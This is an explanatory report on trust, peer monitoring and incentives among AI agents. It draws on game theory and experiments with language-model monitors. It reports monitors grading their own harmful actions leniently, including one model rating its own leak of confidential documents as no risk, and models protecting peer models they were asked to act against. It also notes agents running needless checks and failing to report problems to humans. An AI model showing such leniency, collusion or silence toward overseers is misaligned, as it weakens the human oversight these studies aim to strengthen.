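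A company that wants its agents to obey a monitor's request to stop should name the monitor in the agents' instructions and specify which actions it may halt. The agents also need a way to confirm who sent the request, because a single sentence of text was enough to influence models in both Zhang's tests, which used false messages, and those of Soffer and colleagues, which used unearned credentials.

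## How shared history changes monitoring

After 300 transfers without a known mistake, the payments agent has a good track record with its monitor. The monitor could reasonably check the next transfer less carefully and spend the time on an agent it knows less well, but it might then miss a second payment for the same leaflets.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in checking. Cooperation is only one possible result of trust, though economists often use it as the measure. Other researchers define trust as a belief about another agent's good intentions, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Checks are easier to measure because anyone with the logs can count them. Under the paper's definition, a monitor that checks every transfer doesn't trust the payments agent at all, even if the monitor's messages are friendly.

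### When checking less pays off

Perret and colleagues studied trust with evolutionary game theory, which examines which strategies spread when players copy the more successful ones. Two players play about 50 rounds, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. When T is above 1 and S is below 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who checks what the other did loses points, usually 0.25.

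| Strategy | What the player does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Every round |
| Trusting | Plays tit-for-tat until the other player has shown itself cooperative, then cooperates | Every round at first, then a random quarter of rounds |
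| Exploiting | Cooperates until the other player should trust it, then always defects | Every round until it starts defecting |

A trusting player that catches a defection goes back to tit-for-tat for good. In the main tests, trust took three rounds of cooperation to establish. Two trusting players therefore each make 3 checks at the start and about 12 in the other 47 rounds, and each earns

50 − 0.25 × (3 + 0.25 × 47) ≈ 46.3 points.

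Two tit-for-tat players check in every round and earn only 37.5 points each.

Trust also makes a player easier to exploit. If a trusting player checks a share p of rounds, an exploiter can defect about 1/p times in a long game before the trusting player notices. With p at 25%, the exploiter defects about four times and earns only about 10 points, even if T is 2, the highest value in the study. It would have earned far more from lasting cooperation. With p at 4%, it could defect about 21 times in 50 rounds and earn about 45 points, nearly as much as an honest partner.

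In simulated populations of 100 players, the trusting strategy was the most common one in the prisoner's dilemma when checking reduced a player's payoff moderately. When checking reduced the payoff greatly, most players always defected. Lowering the rate of spot checks from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in games with less temptation to defect.

Trusting players also cope better with accidental defections. A tit-for-tat player responds to one by defecting, which its partner may then copy. A trusting player usually doesn't notice it, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds.

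The model shows that checking less can be a good policy even when some players take advantage of it, provided the relationship is long, spot checks continue and each defection does limited damage. An agent that can delete a database doesn't meet the last condition. The model is also a simple game between equals who follow fixed rules for when to check and never regain trust once they have lost it.

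### What agents do with a reliable teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured the same kind of trust in language models. Four agents are trapped in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents support an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, propose a password, or pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's part independently. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that proposed it. If nobody proposes a password, a random agent dies. An agent that escapes keeps its remaining coins as its score.

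Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. Nobody told the agents when this scripted teammate was wrong, so they had to work it out from conflicting answers or a failed password. The agents carried a summary of earlier games into each new one. Chen compared them with copies of the same model that had no memory of earlier games, which separates trust from a model's general caution. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

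| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Change | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked far less after seeing a few reliable games. GPT-5.1 seems to have learned to trust the whole team, not only the scripted teammate. Its agents without memory aimed just 7% of their checks at that teammate, so most of the checks that GPT-5.1 later dropped had been on copies of itself.

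When the teammate failed in the first game, the models developed less of this trust. Opus and GPT-5.1 still checked less than they would have without memory, but Gemini Pro checked about as much as it would have if it had never met the teammate. Sonnet's average was almost the same whether the teammate failed in the first game or was reliable, although Chen describes checking after an early failure as settling well above the level for a reliable teammate. But when the teammate failed in games 4 and 5, after three reliable games, Sonnet's average rose to 2.87 checks and Opus's to 2.51.

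The models also differed in how they divided their checks among teammates. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the culprit and Gemini Pro 28%, compared with 7% and 3% without memory. The two Claude models stayed at about 25%, the share expected if they checked everyone equally. Chen concludes that they became warier of the whole team. But Opus seems to have singled out the culprit to some extent, because it checked that teammate roughly three times as often as in the reliable runs and the others only about a third more often.

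Sonnet aimed more of its checks at a teammate after two failures in a row than after two failures further apart. When the teammate was wrong in games 1 and 2, it received 57% of Sonnet's checks. When it was wrong in games 1 and 5, it received 24%, although the second failure was more recent. An agent that only counted failures wouldn't do this. Chen suggests that two adjacent failures fit easily into a story that the teammate is unreliable, which the agent then carries forward in its summary. This is plausible, but each of these results comes from only ten runs.

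GPT-5.1, which formed the most trust, had the highest score in every version of the game, and Gemini Flash, which formed almost none, had the lowest. In the versions where the teammate sometimes failed, 84% of GPT-5.1 agents survived, compared with 44% of Gemini Flash agents. Nearly all of the Gemini Flash deaths happened because nobody had proposed a password. However, the game penalizes caution, since one check uses a quarter of an agent's coins and each delay can kill someone. A payments agent can usually wait an hour without doing much harm, so the ranking might be very different for payments agents.

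### Whether agents check the right things

An agent that checks less may be dropping the wrong checks. A check is worth making if

chance that it changes the decision × average saving when it does > cost of the check.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. In each, a model made three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, test it, help it or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56% to 81%.

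In 32 scenarios, the best first choice was to skip the tests on offer. Claude Sonnet 5 ran one anyway in 29 of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models ran 108 needless tests, of which 61 would not have reduced the expected loss even without a penalty for testing. In one case, six of the models ran a test that carried a penalty of 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

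A model can buy too many tests and still miss useful evidence. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to divide the work in a way that cost slightly more but would show how well a partner performed. Sonnet 5 chose the cheaper option in 14 of them. Yet in seven matching scenarios that offered an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of whether trust is well calibrated. Chen's results show that some models trust a reliable team more, but they don't show that the models trust it the right amount.

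Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability that a partner was reliable. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. So at least part of the difficulty is turning a correct belief about a partner into a good decision.

Models may also form that belief from the wrong evidence. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. The models then had to answer a new question using both peers' answers to it. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on this task with a reward for correct answers, then secretly swapped the peers, so that the one with the good record was now wrong.

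When the peers explained their reasoning, the swap lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems only from 86.5% to 81.1%, and Llama 3.2-3B's from 86.5% to 83.8%. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. These models had mostly learned to judge how convincing the new answers looked. This protected them from the swap but not from convincing wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 49% for Qwen and 32% for Llama when both peers were wrong.

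To make models use the record, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first reads only the past rounds and writes a profile of each peer, then reads the new question and the peers' answers alongside those profiles. With this split and an extra training reward for naming the reliable peer, Qwen answered every question correctly in the ordinary test. Without the split, the extra reward made Qwen worse, because Qwen learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers. All the maths percentages match fractions with a denominator of 37, so the test was probably very small.

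Larger models benefited without any training. On 90 general-knowledge questions where three of four peers argued for wrong answers, the split raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 88% to 99%. But because the model relied on the record, its accuracy fell by more than 40% when Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers. They warn that agents could grow to rely too heavily on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over.

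### A good record before a rare failure

A short record is weak evidence about rare failures. If one in four of the payments agent's transfers were a duplicate, it would still make ten good transfers in a row about 6% of the time. If a check costs £20 and always catches a £2,400 duplicate, checking is worthwhile when more than one transfer in 120 is a duplicate. An agent with that error rate would make 300 good transfers in a row about 8% of the time, so even the record at the start of this section is too short to justify stopping the checks. About 360 good transfers would bring the chance below 5%.

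The monitor must also have checked those 360 transfers. If it checks only a quarter of all transfers, the agent has to make 1,440 before the monitor has as much evidence. A monitor that assumes the unchecked transfers were fine will count hidden duplicates as successes, and its trust will grow without new evidence. The record also has to cover similar work, since hundreds of small invoices reveal little about how the agent will handle its first large one.

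*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that human experts and beginners alike stop properly checking a system that is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. People also get worse at noticing a signal as it becomes rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) draws hypotheses about language models from these findings, but warns against assuming that the models share the same mechanism, because the human problem comes from attention and physiology.

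A language model may reason that it no longer needs to check a teammate. In Chen's game, agents cited a teammate's perfect record as their reason to stop checking. However, no teammate in that experiment had more than three reliable games before a failure, and the longest records that Zhou and colleagues used covered eight rounds. None of these studies tested how an AI monitor responds when the agent it monitors succeeds hundreds of times and then has one serious failure.

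A company can limit the danger by having the monitor check every large or irreversible payment, whatever the agent's record. The monitor should use the record only to decide how many of the other payments to sample.

### Leniency towards familiar work

Shared history can also change how a monitor judges the work it does check. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. In one setting, the model reviewed the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done.

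In a test on code changes, models' ratings separated working from failing changes almost perfectly in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when a model rated its own change in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply. The models mostly raised their ratings of bad changes rather than good ones. In one setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself.

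The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Telling a model that it had written the code changed its average rating by only about half a point out of ten. In the code test, the bias disappeared when a different model had written the changes, even if they appeared in the conversation as the monitor's own. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

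These results are mainly a reason not to let a worker approve its own actions in the same conversation. A monitor usually receives a peer's action as outside information, much as it would in a new conversation. The tasks were short, so it isn't clear whether a monitor becomes more lenient during a long project with the same worker.

A monitor might also treat another agent differently if it believes they are the same model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested this with conversations in which one agent insulted another that was doing competent work. A monitor could let the conversation continue or step in, but stepping in would leave about 30 other conversations unreviewed. The researchers changed only the model name they gave the insulted agent.

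Monitors stepped in 2.5 percentage points more often when the insulted agent had the monitor's name, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be an exception at first, stepping in 85% of the time for an agent with its own name and 63% for the others. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the test with more trials, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of monitor mattered much more, with Grok 4.3 stepping in 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 24%.

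How often Opus stepped in also depended on how many other conversations this left unreviewed. In a related test, it always stepped in when this left at most one unreviewed, but did so 48% of the time when it left 30 and 18% when it left 200. Players in the evolutionary model likewise monitored less when monitoring reduced their payoffs more.

The named agent in this experiment was the victim, so the result doesn't show whether a monitor would be lenient towards a misbehaving agent that shares its name. Names did matter in another test, where two agents in the same department bought supplies from separate budgets. Opus gave the other agent money in 55% of sessions when it was labelled Claude Opus 4.8 and in 21% when it was labelled GPT-5.5, whichever model it really was. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides more direct evidence of leniency. It reports that models asked to act against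 another model sometimes protected it, and did so more after friendly interactions.

### Hidden names, fresh contexts and outside monitors

One proposed remedy is to hide the workers' identities from the monitor. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, describes a system in which several models assess political statements and a supervising model combines their results. He proposes removing the model names from everything the supervisor reads, while keeping them in the logs for later audits. The supervisor would still see each model's role, such as critic, which it needs to interpret the assessment. It might recognise a model by its writing style, though Dietrich thinks this is unlikely in short texts. He has not tested the design.

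Debates between models provide some support for hiding workers' identities from the monitor. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that hiding who had written each answer reduced harmful changes of mind more than helpful ones. But hiding names probably wouldn't prevent the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, since stating the author had so little effect. Hiding everything about a worker's identity would also make its track record useless, because the monitor couldn't check a reliable worker less or a careless one more. A permanent neutral label, such as "agent 3", would keep the record while hiding which model the worker is, but the monitor would still remember friendly dealings with agent 3.

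A fresh context removes those memories, and Khullar and colleagues' results are good evidence that it makes a model judge its own work more accurately. It also costs little, because the monitor can run on the same model as the worker. But the monitor loses the worker's track record too. In Chen's game, the four larger models made two to seven times as many checks without memory as they did with a reliable teammate. A developer could give the new monitor a short factual record of the worker's checked actions, like the profiles in Zhou and colleagues' method. None of these studies tested a monitor that had both a fresh context and such a record.

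A fresh context doesn't guarantee a better review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. The new session lacked the original request, which may have made some errors harder to find.

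A monitor from another model family may help more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models that solved problems and judged one another's answers. It measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

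Models gained the least from judging their own answers and usually the most from having a model in another family judge them. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-review may have helped little partly because some models already check their answers while they work, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their answers.

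Song's results are more mixed. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, was no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude was. Song also could not confirm that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited, which weakens the comparison.

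Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Some of the experiments with group labels suggest that workers may also discount corrections from an outsider. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore test it on work by the company's own agents and count the errors it finds that the first monitor misses, instead of assuming that a different maker is enough.

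## What gives an agent reason to monitor its peers

A second monitor helps only if it does the checking, and a peer also has its own task to finish. Suppose ten departments of the company each run a payments agent and share all losses equally. If one payment in 50 is a £2,400 duplicate, a check saves the company £48 on average and costs £20 of the checking agent's time, a net gain of £28. But the checking agent's department pays the full £20 and gets back only a tenth of the saving, or £4.80. Agents that look after their own departments' budgets will therefore each leave the checking to the others.

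An agent may gain by breaking a rule in a way that harms the group, which is the first-order problem of enforcement. Checks and penalties can solve it, but they create a second-order problem because they benefit the whole group while the burden falls on the agent that checks or punishes.

### The problem among people

Economists studied peer monitoring long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, Varian (1989) pointed out that information that is hard for a lender or employer to get may be easy for the borrowers or workers to get. His main example was the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to individuals in groups of five. Two members could borrow first, two more could apply once the first two were repaying, and the fifth came last. If one member fell behind, the whole group risked losing access to credit, so the others had a reason to monitor that member.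 The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders in the country recovered 30% to 40%, though they also differed from Grameen in other ways.

The company could similarly charge a missed duplicate to the department whose agent should have caught it. A check would then save that department the whole £48.

Shared liability has to be strong enough that members will refuse a bribe. In Varian's model, a bad borrower offers to split their loan among the other members in return for a place in the group. If the bank lends to everyone at once, the members refuse only if a good project returns more than twice the loan. If it lends to them one at a time, the bad borrower may default before a member's turn comes, so a group of four refuses as long as a good project returns more than about 1.33 times the loan.

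Varian also asked whether a monitor should make the right action cheaper or the wrong one more expensive. Taking a dollar off the cost of the right action is worth more to the employer than adding a dollar to the cost of the wrong one, because it makes cheating less attractive and also makes the job easier to accept. The second advantage probably disappears when the worker is a company's own AI agent, which can't turn the job down.

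Having more monitors may not help. The economist Khalil analysed cases where several parties share one agent and can each monitor it. If they can't coordinate or verify one another's monitoring, each relies on the others, and together they may do very little monitoring.

People sometimes pay to enforce rules even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Every token a student put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor lost 0.6. In half of the rounds, the students could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. If all the students were selfish and knew it, none would be expected to pay for this, and the option would make no difference to their contributions.

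| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |

The students punished a group member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below the group's average. The reshuffled groups are more informative, because a student who paid to punish someone would almost certainly never benefit from that person's better behaviour. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment largely to anger at free riders. If they are right, people partly overcome the second-order problem through anger, which an AI agent may not have or act on.

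### An inspection game

Even an agent rewarded for catching violations may check too little, because it earns the reward only when there are violations to catch. Economists study this problem with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a game to AI agents.

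Suppose a worker gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 if the monitor catches it. A check costs the monitor 1, a catch pays it 20, and a check never misses a violation. Let c be the share of actions that the monitor checks and v the share that are violations. On average,

the worker gains 10 − 50c from a violation, and

the monitor gains 20v − 1 from a check.

If the monitor checked everything, the worker would never break the rule, and the monitor would be wasting its effort. If it then stopped checking, the worker would break the rule every time. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is a mixed one in which both act partly at random. Each side must be indifferent between its two options, so both averages must be zero:

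10 − 50c = 0, so c = 10/50 = 20%

20v − 1 = 0, so v = 1/20 = 5%.

The monitor checks 20% of actions, and 5% of actions are violations. If the penalty doubles to 100, the checking rate c falls to 10/100, or 10%, but the violation rate v stays at 5% because the penalty doesn't appear in the monitor's equation. The table shows the effects of this change and two others per 1,000 actions.

| | Actions checked | Violations | Violations not caught |
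|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 200 | 50 | 40 |
| Penalty doubled to 100 | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 40 | 200 | 25 | 20 |
| Each needless check costs a further 4 | 200 | 208 | 167 |

The harsher penalty halves the number of checks, but slightly more violations get through. To reduce violations, the developer has to change the monitor's payoffs. A bigger reward for catching violations halves their number. Penalizing the monitor for checking honest work makes violations four times as common, though it might seem a sensible way to discourage false alarms.

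These long-run results assume that each side adjusts to the other. A harsher penalty could reduce violations until the monitor learned that checking had become less worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so agents that learn gradually may drift away from it.

### Adjusting both sides' rewards

Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards as the agents learn. They trained a solver and an auditor, both built on a small Qwen coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the problem. The auditor read the program and either wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail or let the program pass.

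The developer valued a correct program that the auditor passed at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1, and these values stayed fixed. The rewards used in training were separate, and a controller chose them from eight ready-made sets. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a set, trained the solver with the auditor fixed, then trained the auditor with the solver fixed. It tested both on problems kept out of training and used the score to update its estimate of how good that set was. It favoured sets that had done well recently but still tried sets whose estimates were uncertain.

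The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% with the best fixed set of rewards and at 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor.

On 400 new problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the solver submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems. Scored by the developer's own values, it did worse than the original model.

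The experiment shows that adapting the rewards can make a solver more selective about when it answers and more accurate when it answers. It is weaker evidence about monitoring. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, and they counted a wrong program as misconduct even if the solver could not have known it was wrong. Fewer errors by the solver also don't show that the auditor kept checking, which is the problem the inspection game raises.

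### Paying agents in an internal currency

When agents have different owners, no single developer can train them all. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme that pays such agents to check one another. Its example is a website where agents post content that must follow certain rules.

An agent pays one token to submit a post. Other agents can volunteer to check it before it appears, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The checker earns nothing for approving a post but receives 1/b tokens for catching a violation, where b is the share of posts that break the rules. If one post in five breaks the rules, a catch pays five tokens. A check then earns 0.2 × 5 = 1 token on average, which is the price of a post. Agents volunteer when they run low on tokens, because they can't post without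 them.

Agents, not the operator, pay the rewards for catching violations. For each catch, a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the agent that made it. The token that an agent pays to post also goes to a randomly chosen agent, so the total number of tokens stays constant. If there were too many tokens, nobody would need to earn more by checking, and if there were too few, agents often couldn't afford to post. Fines wouldn't work, because a violator could leave and rejoin under another name. Rejoining brings no free posts, since newcomers start with no tokens.

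Monitoring can be perfect if violations are accidental. Alechina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a volunteer checks every post and no violation appears on the site. They also prove that perfect monitoring is impossible if violations are deliberate, for much the same reason as in the inspection game. If agents were certain to get caught, they would stop breaking the rules. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would again gain by breaking the rules.

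The operator can still make deliberate violations as rare as it likes. Suppose a post that breaks the rules is worth κ to the agent that submits it, and an honest post is worth 1. After agents submit their posts, the operator randomly selects a share of 1 − 1/κ for checking. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so it is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as an honest one. If κ is 2, the operator has half of the posts checked.

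The operator also chooses a violation rate it can tolerate, β\*, and pays 1/β\* tokens for a catch. At a rate of 1%, a catch pays 100 tokens. If the actual rate β moves away from the target, the share of posts checked becomes

1 − β\*/(βκ).

With κ at 2, this rises from a half to three-quarters when violations are at 2% instead of 1%, and the increase discourages violations. If violations fall below 1%, the operator checks less, which tempts agents to break the rules more often. The scheme needs a few violations because the checkers' income depends on finding them.

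It also needs several conditions that many systems don't meet:

- A check always finds a violation, and the checker can produce evidence that others can verify almost instantly. This also means that a false accusation earns nothing.
- There are many agents, they care about future earnings, and any of them can check any other. In simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theory's prediction with 1,000 agents but strayed about ten times as far with 100.
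- Enough agents take part from the start. There is a second equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and every post appears unchecked, and no agent can gain by being the only one to change. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the operator publish the better strategy and ask agents to follow it.

The double payment for the leaflets would meet the first condition, because the expenses log and the bank record together prove it happened, but a company with three agents would fall far short of the second.

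### What language models do when punishment costs them

The theory assumes that agents respond to payoffs. Several experiments have tested whether language models will accept a lower payoff to enforce a rule, and whether that enforcement helps.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game much like the students'. At the start of each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend tokens from a separate budget of 20 and keep the rest. Each token they spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

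| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished. All nine models and settings preferred rewards, whereas people mostly punished. A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, so the models could use their budget to help a peer without reducing the group's total. o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions, where others could have punished it, and explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

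GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with sanctions but almost never punished anyone, so joining such a group is a poor sign that an agent will enforce anything. The experiment always let agents choose their group, so it doesn't show whether the sanctions raised contributions.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared contributions with and without the option to punish, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Punishing a player cost one token and took three from that player. The option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

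One reason is that some models punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model mainly punished low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly. Teo warns that the choice of targets changed with the wording of the instructions, and that the software recorded any unreadable answer as no punishment.

There was also less free riding to correct. Without punishment, people's contributions fell to about 3 tokens by the last round, while the models still contributed between 8 and 16. Teo also found that the models barely adjusted their play from round to round, and a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't change its behaviour in response.

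Punishment worked much better in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025). Eight agents running on Llama 3 played a game in which two groups of four each split a restaurant bill, so every agent had an incentive to order the expensive meal. The prompts gave each agent a strategy. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. Cooperator-punishers ordered the cheap meal and punished those who didn't. Moralists also punished agents that had failed to punish, a direct attempt to solve the second-order problem. The rest ordered the cheap meal and never punished anyone.

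After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random and copied the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^−(other's score − own score)).

An agent two points behind would switch strategies 88% of the time. When the researchers left the size of the penalty to the model, the reluctant cooperators took over in both populations tested. When the researchers stated that punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, the reluctant cooperators disappeared and the two punishing strategies won.

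The three studies differ in who decided to punish and in how behaviour could change.

| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Teo | Warnakulasuriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to punish | The model | The model | The prompt, for each strategy |
| Penalty for each unit spent | 3 | 3 | Unstated, 3 or 6 |
| How behaviour could change | The model chose again each round | The model chose again each round | Software spread the strategies that scored well |
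| Outcome | Mostly rewards, with cooperation varying by model | Slightly less cooperation | More cooperation when the penalty was stated |

The size of the penalty can't explain why punishment failed for Teo, because a ratio of three to one was enough in the restaurant. The punishers in the restaurant were told to punish and knew whom to target, and a formula removed strategies that lost points. The stated penalties mattered because they went into the scores that the formula compared. The study therefore shows that assigned punishers can drive out free riders if the penalty is large enough, but not that a language model would take on the role without being assigned it. The study had only one run for each combination of population and penalty.

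Models that write their own rules might not assign any agent to monitor its peers. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared agents that voted on their own rules with agents that received rules from an automated search. In a public goods game, the search found a rule telling agents to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. The agents that wrote their own rules never proposed this in 30 runs. Some proposed a 5% penalty for low contributions but didn't make any agent responsible for imposing it.

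Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to approve sanctions against its own members. A simpler explanation may be that the agents had few chances to punish and a reason not to. Ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, the only one of the three games with a tool for paying to punish. An overseer also removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so an agent that spent its tokens on punishment risked being removed.

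### Incentives or an assigned role

None of these experiments shows language models sustaining cooperation by choosing to punish others at a loss to themselves. A developer that runs all of the agents should therefore assign the monitoring instead of relying on incentives. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the main reasons agents didn't alert a human was that reporting wasn't their task. Assigning the job removes that reason, and giving checks a separate budget keeps them from competing with the agent's other work.

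Assignment can also break the circle in the inspection game. Suppose software picks a random 25% of actions and the monitor has to check them, whatever it expects to find. A violation then brings the worker

10 − 0.25 × 50 = −2.5

on average, so a worker that responds to payoffs will stop breaking the rule. A harsher penalty now helps as well, because with a penalty of 100 any checking rate above 10% is enough. If the monitor catches only 80% of the violations it checks, the original game needs a rate above 25%.

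This assumes that the monitor follows its instructions even when it rarely finds anything, although agents tend to check less after good experience. It also assumes that the worker knows the checking rate or has learned it from training. The developer still has to consider incentives, because a monitor whose training penalises needless checks may learn to check less as the workers improve, even against its instructions. The monitor's training should reward it for checking the selected actions properly, including those that turn out to be harmless.

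Somebody also has to check that the monitor does its job, but perhaps not all the time. Marx and Squintani (2009) showed that an employer can sometimes get high effort by telling team members to monitor one another and penalising a failure to monitor only if the team's output is poor. This arrangement suits work whose quality is soon obvious. It would guard poorly against a rare disaster, because the output could look excellent for months while no team member was monitoring the others.

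Incentives are more useful when agents belong to different companies and no one can give orders to all of them. Paying an agent in tokens affects its behavior only if its instructions or training direct it to earn them, or if its owner changes the agent when its income falls. The payments also have to depend on how well the agent monitors, which is much easier to arrange when a violation leaves proof.

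Rules that suit one set of payoffs can do harm when the payoffs change. Niranjani and colleagues designed their search for one game, in which the rules it found scored 0.47 out of a possible 0.60 or so and the agents' own rules scored 0.38. They then changed the game so that the group got back only 0.75 tokens for each token contributed. The rules from the search still made agents contribute and punish those who refused, and they scored 0.48, lower than the agents' own rules (0.54) or no rules (0.51). A company that assigns an agent to enforce a rule should therefore also assign someone to review the rule.

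Sometimes software can remove the need for punishment. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 agents bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. They tested eight arrangements, including one that let agents pay to sanction others. The best was mediation, in which agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that carried it out for them. Ng and Shen's strongest attack cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trading continued. Such a program has no other work to neglect, though it can enforce only terms that software can carry out.

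## Reputation, false reports and abuse of the power to stop others

Suppose the company wants a new printing firm, and one firm's agent offers a good price. The company can't assign a monitor to another firm's agent, and it has never dealt with this one before. Other customers may have. If they share what they observed, the agent has a reputation, which the company can use to decide whether to pay in advance.

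*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, the public history of an agent's conduct, from trust, the private standard that each client sets for a particular task. A client might accept an agent's history for ordering leaflets but not for access to the company's bank account.

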